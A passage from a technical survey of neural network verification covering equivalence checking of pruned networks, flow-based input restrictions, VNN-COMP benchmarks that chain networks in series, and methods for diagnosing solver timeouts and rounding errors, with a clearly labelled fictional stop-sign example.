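W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term carries forward the difference so far, and the other two are small if pruning changed the weights only slightly. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(x) and its counterpart computes ReLU(0.9x), for x between −1 and 1. Interval bounds on each neuron give a difference between −0.9 and 1, and separate linear bounds cannot bring the upper limit below 0.5. But the inputs to the two ReLUs differ by at most 0.1, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.1, and the true range of the difference is 0 to 0.1.

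The networks and regions vary widely:

| Pair of networks | Inputs | Hidden ReLUs in the pair, at most | Input region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 500 | the regions that Katz and colleagues defined in 2017 |
| MNIST classifiers | 784 | 400 to 6,144 | small changes to one image, or to chosen pixels |
| Particle-jet classifiers | 7 or 16 | 80 to 320 | boxes measured in standard deviations of the data |

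The paper lists five hidden layers of 50 ReLUs for each aircraft network, or 250 in total, slightly fewer than the 300 that Katz and colleagues counted. For the first two families, the property is that the outputs differ by less than ε, and each query had a two-minute limit on a single thread of a desktop processor.

| Family | Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 |
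| | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 |
| | Marabou | 110 | 109 |
| | NNEquiv | 37 | 142 |
| | MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 |
| MNIST | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 |
| | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 |
| | Marabou | 10 | 24 |
| | NNEquiv | 0 | 103 |

On the MNIST queries, NNEquiv, an older equivalence-checking tool, found 103 counterexamples and proved no queries, while VeryDiff found 62 counterexamples and proved 352 queries. A tool's success at finding counterexamples therefore does not reliably show whether it can prove the remaining queries, so the 2,149 counterexamples in the 2022 study are weak evidence of that ability.

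The comparison somewhat understates what α,β-CROWN can do, because it normally runs on a GPU but here ran on one CPU thread. It also spent 80% of its time on MNIST tightening the bounds of individual neurons, so the paper warns that the speedups on those queries may be exaggerated, though the numbers of solved queries are accurate. α,β-CROWN still proved 175 MNIST queries with two networks in the merged file. The networks are far larger than those of 2022, but each query covers small changes to one image rather than every possible image.

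VeryDiff splits only the inputs, so it isn't complete. Input splitting is normally a poor choice with 784 pixels, but it can work when the first round of bounds is almost tight enough, and when only a few chosen pixels vary, since VeryDiff drops every input whose range is zero.

#### Same label instead of similar scores

Bounding the difference does not help if the property is only that both networks choose the same label. Let Δ be the first network's scores minus the second's. If the first network prefers label k to label j by a margin m, the second prefers it by

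m − (Δ_k − Δ_j).

The margin m may be arbitrarily close to zero, so the bounds on Δ can prove that the label stays the same only if Δ_k − Δ_j is never positive. This must hold for every pair of labels that the first network might choose between, which is very unlikely. On these queries, tracking the difference made VeryDiff slower.

The paper therefore applies the property only where the reference network is confident. If its confidence, as a softmax probability, is at least δ, then its margin over every other label is at least

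t = ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9 this is about 2.2, so it's enough to show that Δ_k − Δ_j stays below 2.2. Like a detector, the confidence threshold determines which inputs the property applies to. On the particle-jet networks, VeryDiff proved 77 queries of this kind and α,β-CROWN proved 18. VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster on the queries that both solved.

Some of these guarantees cover very little. For three networks, both tools reached the same threshold, δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, which requires a margin of about 16. The paper calls this guarantee extremely limited.

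These gains are unlikely to carry over to a driving network paired with a stop-sign detector. VeryDiff works layer by layer on networks of equal depth and relies on their weights being similar. A specification network trained independently of the checked network, as Xie and colleagues recommend, is unlikely to meet either condition. The general solvers' results on the merged file are a better guide for such a pair, although they also come from pairs of similar networks.

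### A generator in place of an autoencoder

Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, restricted a classifier's inputs to realistic images with a generator instead of an autoencoder; Neider was also an author of the 2022 study. Their generator is a flow, a network that computes an invertible function and turns random noise into data. Each of its layers divides its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and returns

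y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂ + m(x₁),

where m is a small ReLU network. Subtracting m(y₁) undoes the layer.

Volume-preserving layers map the most probable region of the noise exactly onto the most probable region of images. With a suitable choice of noise, linear constraints on the latent input can therefore describe "the most typical 1% of images". An autoencoder instead requires the user to choose an error threshold ε, which doesn't correspond to such a percentage.

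A drawback of invertible networks is that they need as many inputs as outputs. For images of 10 × 10 pixels, the flow has 100 latent inputs, whereas the generator for the taxiing aircraft had four. Putting the flow in front of the classifier therefore does not make input splitting practical.

Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a flow with three such layers of 100 neurons for each digit and merged each with classifiers of one to 15 layers. To measure scaling, they chose a property that holds, because a solver could otherwise find a counterexample early and explore little of the search space. The property was that the classifier labels as 0 everything the flow for the digit 0 produces from a part of the most typical 1%. They tested it with Marabou and ERAN, which propagates bounds and cannot return counterexamples.

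Marabou's and ERAN's running times grew linearly with the depth of the classifier and stayed within seconds, although Marabou was up to 70 times slower. With the one-layer classifier, however, Marabou's time rose steeply as the input region grew, and it reached the 200-second limit on a region that ERAN verified in 20 milliseconds.

Abu Zaid and colleagues suspect that Marabou's initial bounds settle most of the problem on a small region but not on a larger one. This agrees with the earlier finding that the size of the region drives the number of unstable ReLUs. The depth experiment probably ran on regions where bound propagation settled nearly all of the problem, so queries that need a long search may scale very differently from the linear growth it found.

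Flows of this type and the 2022 networks use only ReLUs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) extends the approach to generators with sigmoids. When a proof fails, its method refines the approximation of the sigmoids and tries again, whereas earlier methods used one fixed approximation and had to stop.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the size of the specification network while keeping the checked network fixed, so their results don't show how detector size alone affects solver time. Abu Zaid and colleagues changed the classifier and the region but not the number of layers in the flow. In the equivalence benchmarks, both networks grow together. Xie and colleagues changed both networks, the image size and the property between rows of their table.

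Simply training detectors of several sizes would not settle the question, because each would fire on different images and so define a different property. A cleaner experiment would enlarge one detector without changing what it computes:

1. Choose a checked network, a detector and an input region for which the property holds and the solver finds a proof within a few minutes. Make sure that the detector fires on at least one image in the region, so that the checked network matters.
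2. Use Li and Nguyen's ReluSplitter to make versions of the detector with 10, 20, 40 and 80 extra unstable ReLUs.
3. For each version, make a control with the same number of extra ReLUs that stay stable.
4. Run every version on two solvers with the same time limit. Record the number of unstable ReLUs in each network, the root bound, the number of subproblems, the time and any timeout.

With 50 starting queries and a half-hour limit per run, this comes to 900 runs and at most 450 machine-hours. The useful result would be how many times the subproblem count doubles per added unstable ReLU. If 20 more unstable ReLUs in the detector raise the count from 1,000 to 8,000, that is three doublings, or 0.15 per ReLU, compared with 1 in the worst case.

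Because ReluSplitter adds no new linear pieces, the experiment would probably underestimate the solver time a larger trained detector needs. A second run with detectors of different widths, all trained to copy the same original, could measure the difference. It should compare only the queries that hold for every detector, since the solver stops early when it finds a counterexample, which could happen for some widths and not others.

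For networks in series, an even simpler method is to add one of the flow's layers followed by that layer's inverse. This leaves the output unchanged but adds two copies of the ReLUs in m. The pair has no net effect on x₂, but linear bounds leave a gap, as they do for two identical networks side by side. Repeating the pair would therefore show how the search and the bound error grow with the length of the upstream network, while the checked network and the true answer stay the same.

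## How far competition benchmarks with networks in series have scaled

Networks in series have a much better verification record than detectors and autoencoders, largely because VNN-COMP has included merged files of this kind since 2023 and runs many solvers on them under the same rules. In the 2025 edition, α,β-CROWN solved 308 of the 314 queries in the six benchmarks below, and 265 of its answers were proofs. The 2022 study of detectors and autoencoders produced only 50 proofs, but most of its properties were false and so could not be proved.

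### How the competition works

A benchmark is a set of related queries, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The people who propose a benchmark set its time limits, which should total at most six hours. The developers of each tool choose one of three rented machines that cost about the same. One has 64 processor threads and no GPU, and the other two each have a GPU but fewer threads. The organisers run all the tools and extend the time limits to allow for slow startup.

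A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives every benchmark the same weight. One more solved query therefore adds 8.3 points on the smallest benchmark described here, which has 12 queries, and 0.09 on one with 1,080.

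Kaulen and colleagues say that participants fixed their settings before the organisers released the final test queries. The developers still knew the benchmarks and could tune for each one. NNV's developers, for example, choose a different method for each benchmark, though NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. The solved counts measure what a tool can do when its own developers configure it, so somebody with a new merged query may do worse at first.

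### What the six benchmarks contain

| Benchmark | Parts joined in the file | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Queries | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | Image generator, then discriminator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 17 min |
| Dist-shift | Image generator, then digit classifier | 342,000 to 855,000 | 8 | 72 | 5 min |
| LinearizeNN | Image generator, then taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 15 min |
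| Cersyve | Control policy, system dynamics, safety certificate | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 1.5 min |
| LSNC-ReLU | Controller, dynamics network, Lyapunov function | 275 | 6 | 80 | 27 s |
| ml4acopf | Power-flow predictor, then grid equations | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 69 | 10 min |

The time limits are averages from the 2026 budgets that Ladner and colleagues list, and the 2025 limits may have differed. The budgets for LinearizeNN and ml4acopf are 15 and 11.5 hours, well over the six hours the rule allows.

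#### Generators in front of another network

The generator in cGAN draws what a car's front camera would see with another vehicle at a given distance. Its five inputs are that distance and four noise values that control the surroundings, and its output is an image of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. The discriminator takes the image and returns a realism score and an estimate of the distance. Each query restricts all five inputs to small ranges and requires the estimate to stay within a slightly wider range than the input distance, with the same centre. For example, if the input distance is between 9.5 and 10.5 metres, the estimate might have to be between 9 and 11.

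Here the generator is the checked network and the discriminator is the specification network, so a proof is only as reliable as the discriminator's estimates. A proof shows that the two networks agree about the distance, but they were trained against each other and could both be wrong in the same way. Xie and colleagues recommended separate training data for this reason.

The Dist-shift benchmark comes from the Marabou developers. Its generator takes an MNIST image and a short latent vector that describes a slant, and passes the slanted image to a classifier. For each query, a separate network outside the merged file computes the average slant for that image. The solver must then determine whether the classifier labels the image correctly for every slant in a ball around that average.

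The competition's overview lists 792 inputs for this benchmark, but 784 of them are the pixels of an MNIST image that each query fixes, so only eight inputs vary. In the earlier example of a first-layer neuron that reads 784 pixels, the pre-activation value could move by 3.92 either way. With eight varying inputs, it could move by only 0.04. Input splitting is worth trying with so few varying inputs, though someone who chose a search strategy from the size of the input layer would rule it out.

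LinearizeNN reuses the aircraft generator and controller that Katz, Corso and colleagues built. The verifier has to show that, in a given part of the input space, the steering command y stays close to a linear formula in the inputs x:

A·x + b + L ≤ y ≤ A·x + b + U,

where L and U are the lower and upper error margins. Proving this for every part lets an engineer replace the networks with a set of simple formulas when analysing the aircraft's motion.

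The property relates the output to the input, which VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express. The benchmark therefore adds a connection that carries x past both networks to the output, followed by a linear layer. Such a layer can, for example, compute y − A·x − b, which turns the property into limits on the layer's output.

This also affects how tight the bounds are. If the networks compute exactly 0.5x for x between 0 and 1, and the formula is also 0.5x, bounding the two terms separately puts their difference between −0.5 and 0.5. Writing both terms as linear expressions in x lets them cancel, which gives 0.

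#### Control systems and their certificates

A cersyve file contains a safety certificate, a network that marks some states of a controlled system as safe. The query checks that, over the whole state space, every marked state satisfies the safety constraint and the system never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. The second condition depends on the certificate's output at both the current state and the next one, so the query has to chain the policy, the dynamics and the certificate in series. The proposers provide two certificates for each of nine control tasks, one after initial training and one after fine-tuning, and the competition uses 12 of these networks.

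LSNC-ReLU checks a controller for a drone that moves in a vertical plane, which has six state variables. A third network takes the place of the drone's equations of motion, so the merged file contains only ReLUs and no sines or cosines. Each query concerns a ring of states, defined by

c₁ < V(x) < c₂,

where V is the Lyapunov function, the score that has to fall at every step. The ring is interesting because a network's output decides which inputs the property covers, just as a stop-sign detector does. Of the six benchmarks, this one comes closest in form to a detector condition, but it has six inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

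In ml4acopf, a ReLU network takes the demand for electricity across a grid and predicts how to run the generators. The rest of the network file contains the grid's physical equations, not trained layers. It uses sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids to compute how badly the prediction violates each of four types of constraint, such as the limit on the power through a line. The proposers put the equations in the network file because VNN-LIB 1.0 did not support trigonometric functions. They also adjusted the queries so that a simple gradient attack would not easily find counterexamples.

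### What the tools solved in 2025

Each cell gives the number of proofs followed by the number of counterexamples. A dash means the 2025 results list no score for that tool.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | nnenum | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN (21) | 9 + 12 | 9 + 12 | 9 + 12 | – | 7 + 10 | 5 + 11 |
| Dist-shift (72) | 65 + 7 | 65 + 7 | 64 + 7 | 65 + 7 | – | 50 + 4 |
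| LinearizeNN (60) | 59 + 1 | 59 + 1 | 59 + 1 | 59 + 1 | 59 + 1 | 40 + 1 |
| Cersyve (12) | 6 + 6 | 4 + 6 | 2 + 6 | 6 + 5 | – | 0 + 3 |
| LSNC-ReLU (80) | 68 + 12 | – | – | – | – | – |
| ml4acopf (69) | 58 + 5 | – | 36 + 3 | – | – | 17 + 0 |

The table leaves out SobolBox, the seventh tool, because it reports that a property holds after sampling inputs, without proving it. SobolBox also answered all 60 LinearizeNN queries, so six tools have a full score on that benchmark, five of them with proofs.

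Tools solved nearly every query in all three generator benchmarks. Three tools solved every cGAN query, and a different set of three solved every dist-shift query, where PyRAT missed one. The cGAN result is the most striking because the largest merged network has 68 million parameters. PyRAT, running on the machine without a GPU, answered each of the 21 cGAN queries within 16 seconds, including about six seconds of startup. NeuralSAT needed around 140 seconds for two of them, and NNV took 250 seconds for another.

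The tools' results differed much more on Cersyve, although its networks are thousands of times smaller. NeuralSAT and PyRAT each found all six counterexamples, so every query they missed needed a proof. On one of those queries, α,β-CROWN took 8.4 seconds including startup and CORA took 48, while PyRAT gave no answer. CORA solved 11 queries but got the other one wrong, and the penalty reduced its benchmark score to zero.

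The LSNC-ReLU row has results from only one tool, α,β-CROWN, so it is little evidence of what the others can do. In 2025 the benchmark was in the extended track, which contains the benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted to include in the regular track. NeuralSAT's developers list only regular benchmarks as their entries, and the tool has scores on two extended benchmarks but not on this one. PyRAT's developers say that they entered every benchmark, but PyRAT has no result on this one. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, and they describe their new clipping method as especially useful for Lyapunov functions. For a similar control problem, α,β-CROWN is probably a good first choice, but these results don't show that the other tools would fail.

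ml4acopf is the only one of the six benchmarks that no tool solved completely. α,β-CROWN left six of its queries open and PyRAT left 30. It has the largest number of varying inputs, up to 402, and the most kinds of nonlinear function, but the results do not show which of the two matters more.

### Why parameter counts are a poor guide

The same pattern appears in the competition's benchmarks with a single network. These are α,β-CROWN's results on four of them in 2025:

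| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the small transformers, yet none of its queries timed out, while 75 of the 200 queries on the transformers remained unsolved.

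Part of the explanation is that parameter counts include stored zeros. The lattice networks naturally have several separate computation paths, but many tools accept only fully connected layers, so the benchmark's proposer stacked the paths into one network whose weight matrices are mostly zeros. The same thing happens when a user merges two networks side by side. If both have layers of 100 neurons, each network has 10,000 weights between two layers, for a total of 20,000. The merged network instead has a 200-by-200 matrix with 40,000 entries, half of them zero. Merging doubles the parameter count but doesn't change the number of unstable ReLUs.

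The share of queries solved depends on the proposers' choice of queries as well as on the networks. To make the transformer and CIFAR-100 classifier benchmarks harder, they removed every query that a basic round of bound propagation could already prove. Xie and colleagues applied no such filter in 2022, and a user's own queries will not be filtered this way either.

#### Small regions and whole state spaces

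For the benchmarks with networks in series, the size of the input region is the most plausible explanation. A cersyve query covers every state, while queries in the other three benchmarks cover smaller regions. A cGAN query covers small ranges of all five inputs, a dist-shift query covers a ball of slants around one average, and a LinearizeNN query covers one part of an input space that the proposers divided up.

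To see roughly how much this can matter, suppose a verifier can settle any box that is a tenth as wide as the full range in each input dimension. A query about one such box needs one round of bounds, while a query about the entire input space needs 100 rounds if there are two inputs and a million if there are six. Each round takes much less work for a network with 4,000 parameters than for one with 68 million, but a million rounds can easily outweigh that difference.

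The 21 small cGAN boxes were solved in a few seconds each, but proving the property for everything the generator can draw could take days. If each query covered a tenth of the range of each input, a complete proof would need 100,000 queries, or 111 hours at the roughly four seconds PyRAT needed per proof after startup. The braking-car study by Cai, Fan and Bak did cover a whole range of states, which it split into 10,000 cells. With one control step and a convolutional controller at 10 Hz, it took 125 hours, or 45 seconds per cell.

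However, region size alone does not determine difficulty. The lattice queries cover the entire input square, from −2 to 2 in both directions, but this is still a small space because there are only two inputs, and four tools that give proofs solved all 32 queries. The SAT ReLU benchmark, by contrast, encodes logic puzzles as networks with 100 to 35,000 parameters and up to 100 inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 queries, but PyRAT proved only 9 of the 50 that hold. These networks have a single hidden layer, and their difficulty comes from the number of on/off patterns that a solver may have to rule out.

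The time limits also complicate the comparison, since in 2026 they averaged 17 minutes for a cGAN query and a minute and a half for a cersyve query. If the 2025 limits were similar, NeuralSAT's two slowest cGAN queries would have timed out under the cersyve limit, and PyRAT might have proved more cersyve queries under the cGAN limit. PyRAT also ran without a GPU in 2025. Searching a whole state space means bounding a very large number of small boxes, the kind of work a GPU speeds up most, so the hardware may explain some of the gap between PyRAT and α,β-CROWN.

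None of the published results separates these causes. A direct test would widen the ranges of one cGAN network's five inputs step by step until the solvers time out, keeping the time limit fixed. The overview tables list the number of parameters and inputs for every benchmark. A third column with the number of unstable ReLUs at the root would be more useful.

### The 2026 edition

The July 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 queries in 30 benchmarks. Its organisers moved LSNC-ReLU and ml4acopf into the regular track, so at least half of the participants must have voted for them. More tools attempted these two benchmarks than before. NeuralSAT and NNV entered the whole regular track, and CORA entered cGAN for the first time.

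α,β-CROWN came first again. The next places went to vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT and NNV. Vibecheck is new, and its developers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The places depend on the sum of the scores on all benchmarks, so they don't show which tool is best on merged networks, and a tool that enters fewer benchmarks ranks lower. For instance, nnenum solved every LinearizeNN query in 2025 but came eleventh in 2026, two places behind SuperSimple, which does not branch at all. SuperSimple entered every benchmark and nnenum only twelve.

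Comparisons between years are difficult for other reasons. The dist-shift queries date from 2023 and the LinearizeNN queries from 2024, so developers have had time to tune for them. Several tools already had full scores in 2025, so later editions can't measure further progress on these two sets. Kaulen and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year. Comparisons are also affected by changes in the 2026 edition, which replaced the old cGAN queries with a new set of 21 and tightened the rules for accepting counterexamples.

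SuperSimple is partly meant to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. Its developer reasons that a benchmark no longer distinguishes good tools from mediocre ones if a gradient search and one pass of bound propagation can settle nearly all of it. Running SuperSimple is also a useful check on a new multi-network query, because if it proves the query, the user doesn't need to configure a complete verifier.

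#### Queries that declare several networks

VNN-LIB 2.0 is the more important change for multi-network queries. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could read most files in this format. When a file used a feature that a tool did not support, the tool used the 1.0 file instead, in which the networks are already merged. A high score on these benchmarks therefore does not prove that a tool handles separate networks well.

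Four benchmarks in the extended track had no 1.0 version to fall back on. Each has 50 queries with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Two use the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Judging by their names, one compares different networks and the other tests monotonicity, which compares two runs of the same network. Six of the 13 tools entered both: α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, PyRAT, CORA, n2v and SuperSimple. Neither benchmark appears to place networks in series, but they are the first in the competition to test whether solvers can accept several networks as they are.

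Tools handle such queries in different ways. Agate, another new entry, automatically combines the network and the property into a single model, which benchmark proposers used to do by hand. PyRAT uses zonotopes, which describe each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. If the outputs of two networks are 1 + 0.5e and 1 + 0.4e, where e is a shared unknown between −1 and 1, separate intervals allow a difference of up to 0.9. Because the zonotope keeps track of the shared e, it gives a difference of 0.1e, which is at most 0.1.

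### What hand-merged benchmarks leave out

Merging networks by hand shaped the benchmarks as well as their file format. NN4Sys, a benchmark of neural networks for computer systems, started from a database index in which a first-stage network selects the second-stage network that handles each request. Verification tools handled this choice poorly or not at all, so the benchmark's proposers trained one larger network to replace the whole tree of networks. α,β-CROWN solved all 194 NN4Sys queries in 2025, but that result doesn't apply to the original two-stage design.

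Other benchmarks include only the last part of a series in the query. SafeNLP uses a small classifier that detects, for example, when a person asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. A large language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier reads 30 of them. The proposers rephrased each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these queries in 2025. Because the query leaves out the language model, nothing guarantees that a new rephrasing falls inside the box, and much of the box may correspond to no sentence at all.

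MetaRoom does something similar with images. It tests whether a classifier recognises indoor objects when a camera moves very slightly, in some cases by a hundredth of a millimetre. Only the camera's movement varies, and it is a single number. But the benchmark gives each of the 5,376 pixel values its own lower and upper limit, so the solver must also cover images that no camera position could produce. The query therefore loses information in the same way as a box at the interface, before any solver runs. This did little harm with such small movements, and the best tools solved 99 or all 100 of the queries in 2025. With larger movements, it could cause a solver to time out on a query it could otherwise prove.

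None of these benchmarks tests a property like the stop-sign rule, in which a detector's output on the raw pixels determines where the rule applies. In cGAN and LinearizeNN, the image is an intermediate result that depends on four or five numbers. LSNC-ReLU has the right form but does not use images. The competition does include a simplified version of YOLO, a well-known object detector, but as the network being checked. Each of its queries covers small changes to one 52 × 52 colour image, and α,β-CROWN proved 61 of 72 in 2025. That is some evidence that current tools can bound a modest detector near one photograph. A detector used in the specification would have to be bounded together with a second network, over every image that might contain a stop sign, and the competition has not yet included such a query.

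## Finding out why a query times out and whether an answer can be trusted

When a query like the stop-sign rule times out, four tests can help find the cause. A fictional query with made-up numbers shows how to interpret the results.

A driving network f and a stop-sign detector g read the same grey image of 32 × 32 pixels. Each pixel may differ by up to 0.02 from one photograph of a stop sign. Let f(x) be the braking margin, the score for "decelerate" minus the highest other score, and let g(x) be the detector's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The property is that f(x) > 0 whenever g(x) ≥ 0, which is the same as requiring

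h(x) = max(−g(x), f(x)) > 0

for every image in the region. The solver runs for 10 minutes and gives no answer.

### Run each network alone

The joint query contains two single-network queries, "f always brakes" and "g never fires". Proving either one would also prove the joint property, so both are worth running.

| Run | Unstable ReLUs | Root bound | One round of bounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
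| f alone, always brakes | 210 | −1.4 | 0.3 s | counterexample after 1 s |
| g alone, never fires | 90 | −2.1 | 0.2 s | counterexample after 1 s |
| Both, h(x) > 0 | 300 | −0.9 | 0.5 s | timeout after 600 s |

The joint unstable count is the sum of the separate counts, as it should be for networks side by side, so the merge looks correct. The bounding times add up in the same way. If a joint round had taken 3 seconds, the likely cause would be a problem in the merged file, such as weight matrices full of stored zeros. The joint root bound is better than either single-network bound because the solver writes both margins as linear expressions in the same pixels.

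The counterexamples are harmless. One is the photograph itself, on which the detector fires. The other is an image on which f fails to brake, which the rule allows because the detector stays silent there. Together they show that any proof has to use both networks. The one-second times don't indicate how hard a proof would be.

For networks in series, if the root bound is much worse in the joint query than for the checked network on all valid images, the most likely cause is error at the interface.

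Ladner and colleagues report VNN-COMP 2026 results that allow a rough comparison of this kind. PyRAT and vibecheck solved all 186 queries on single aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and CORA solved 184. On the 50 queries that appear to compare two such networks, with a similar time limit, PyRAT solved 40, vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. α,β-CROWN solved every query in both sets. The two sets also test different properties, so the second network may not explain the whole drop.

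### Compare the root bound with an attack

The root bound is a value that h cannot fall below. A gradient attack, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that lowers h, finds a value that h does reach, so the true minimum lies between the two. In the fictional query, the root bound is −0.9 and the attack reaches 0.35. To prove the property, branch and bound has to raise the bound by at least 0.9, which is 72% of the 1.25 gap.

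| Root bound | Lowest value found | Share of the gap to close | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.35 | 72% | Loose bounds, and the property probably holds with room to spare |
| −0.9 | 0.01 | 99% | Loose bounds, and the property barely holds or fails |
| −0.02 | 0.01 | 67% | Tight bounds, so a few splits may be enough, but rounding errors matter |

If the attack finds a value of zero or less, the query is settled and the remaining work is to check the counterexample.

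The attack can miss the true minimum. It is less reliable on h than on a single network because the gradient at any image comes only from the larger of −g and f. Starting the attack from several images on which the detector fires may help.

SuperSimple runs only an attack and root bounds, so its results show how far these two steps usually get. In the 2026 regular track it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. On queries with networks in series, the share it proved at the root varied widely. It proved 53 of the 64 dist-shift queries that hold, 14 of the 59 in LinearizeNN, and none of the six in cersyve, whose queries cover a whole state space. On ml4acopf it proved 17, while α,β-CROWN proved 62. A negative root bound is therefore normal for many of these queries, and how far it is below zero matters more than the fact that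 it is negative.

### Watch the number of open subproblems

Each split removes one open subproblem and creates two. If a share p of the new ones closes immediately, the number of open subproblems changes by 1 − 2p per split on average, so it falls only if p is above one half. With N subproblems open and a steady p above one half, the search needs about

N / (2p − 1)

more splits.

The fictional solver makes 250 splits per second:

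| Time | Splits so far | Open subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 30,000 | 12,000 |
| 6 min | 90,000 | 36,000 |
| 10 min | 150,000 | 60,000 |

The open count grows by 0.4 per split throughout the run, so p stays at 30%. Waiting longer is unlikely to help, so the user should change the query. If p had reached 60% after ten minutes, the 60,000 open subproblems would take about 300,000 more splits, or 20 minutes, to clear, and waiting would make sense.

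A rising count of open subproblems in the first minute means little, because early subproblems are still large and few of them close. A solver that always splits the subproblem with the worst bound also leaves the easy ones open until late, which makes p look too low, so it helps to plot the worst bound among the open subproblems too. If that bound has moved only from −0.9 to −0.8 after 150,000 splits, the solver is not close to a proof.

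Raising the time limit is a poor first response to a timeout. Most of the queries that Li and Nguyen reran with a longer limit timed out again.

### Replace the detector by a constant

To measure how much solver time the detector adds, the user can replace it with a constant "yes" and run the query again. The property then becomes "f always brakes". A proof of this also proves the original property and shows that the detector wasn't needed for the proof. Replacing the detector with a constant "no" makes the property true for every image, so a correctly built query should finish at once.

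In the fictional query, a constant "yes" makes the property false, and the solver stops after a second. A fair comparison needs a requirement that holds in both versions. An attack on f alone finds no braking margin below −0.3, so the user weakens the requirement from f(x) > 0 to f(x) > −0.5 and runs both versions again:

| Version | Splits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant "yes" | 10,000 | 25 s |
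| Real detector | 20,000 | 80 s |

The detector doubles the number of splits and makes each split take 1.6 times as long, so solving takes 3.2 times as long. This slowdown could be different at the original threshold, because the proof depends on the detector's answer there.

The bounds are loose, the property probably holds, and the detector roughly triples the solver's work. The search is not converging, since the number of open subproblems keeps growing, and removing the detector's overhead would not change that. Most of the difficulty is in bounding f, so the first remedies to try are tightening its bounds or shrinking the region.

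Replacing a network with a constant works for a detector that runs beside the checked network. If a generator feeds the checked network, a constant would leave only one image to check, so a box with the same pixel ranges as the generator's output is a more useful replacement. If the query is no easier without the generator's ReLUs, the checked network is probably the bottleneck, although the box also allows images that the generator cannot produce.

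### How rounding can change an answer

A solver's answer can also be wrong. Solvers and networks usually compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors and libraries add the terms of a weighted sum in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

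Rounding errors grow along a series in the same way as bound errors. Suppose rounding adds up to 0.000001 to the output of each network, and each network can double a difference in its input. After ten networks the error can reach

0.000001 × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 0.001.

A margin of 0.0005 would be safe with one network but not with ten. This is a worst case, and typical errors should be smaller.

A long search adds another risk, because a proof is valid only if every subproblem closed correctly. A proof with 60,000 subproblems may include a few that closed by a tiny margin. If the solver logs these margins, it is worth checking the smallest one. Rerunning the query in 64-bit arithmetic, which α,β-CROWN supports, is also a simple check.

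PyRAT's developers design it to be sound under floating-point rounding, but in 2026 they claim this soundness only for runs on a CPU. That year they entered it on a machine with a GPU.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

A counterexample is easy to check. The user runs the input through the original networks, separately and in the environment where they will be used, and tests the property on the outputs. Using the original networks instead of the merged file also catches errors introduced by merging.

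Even this check can be ambiguous near the threshold. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another, a problem they had not seen in earlier editions. They therefore scored the results twice, once accepting only counterexamples that violated the property with no tolerance when replayed, and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table gives the number of incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the regular track.

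| Tool | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The rule is more lenient only towards counterexamples, so it can produce more errors. For every tool, the number of accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as the number of errors rose. NeuralSAT, for instance, went from 1,382 proofs to 1,370 and from 5 errors to 17. Presumably each lost proof was overruled by a counterexample that passed only with the tolerance.

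The higher counts do not show that the proofs were wrong. Ladner and colleagues explain that a property that holds exactly can fail once a tolerance relaxes the constraints. One tool could therefore correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. SobolBox differs because it infers from samples that a property holds, rather than proving it.

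The 2026 rules deal with this by separating two kinds of counterexample. In both, the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers recompute the output on a CPU with fixed software versions. If the recomputed output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts in full and overrules other tools' proofs. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not overrule the proofs. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the reference computation itself rounds.

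The same distinction is useful outside the competition. An input that violates the property by less than 10⁻⁴ is a reason to distrust the network near that input, whichever verdict the solver returns.

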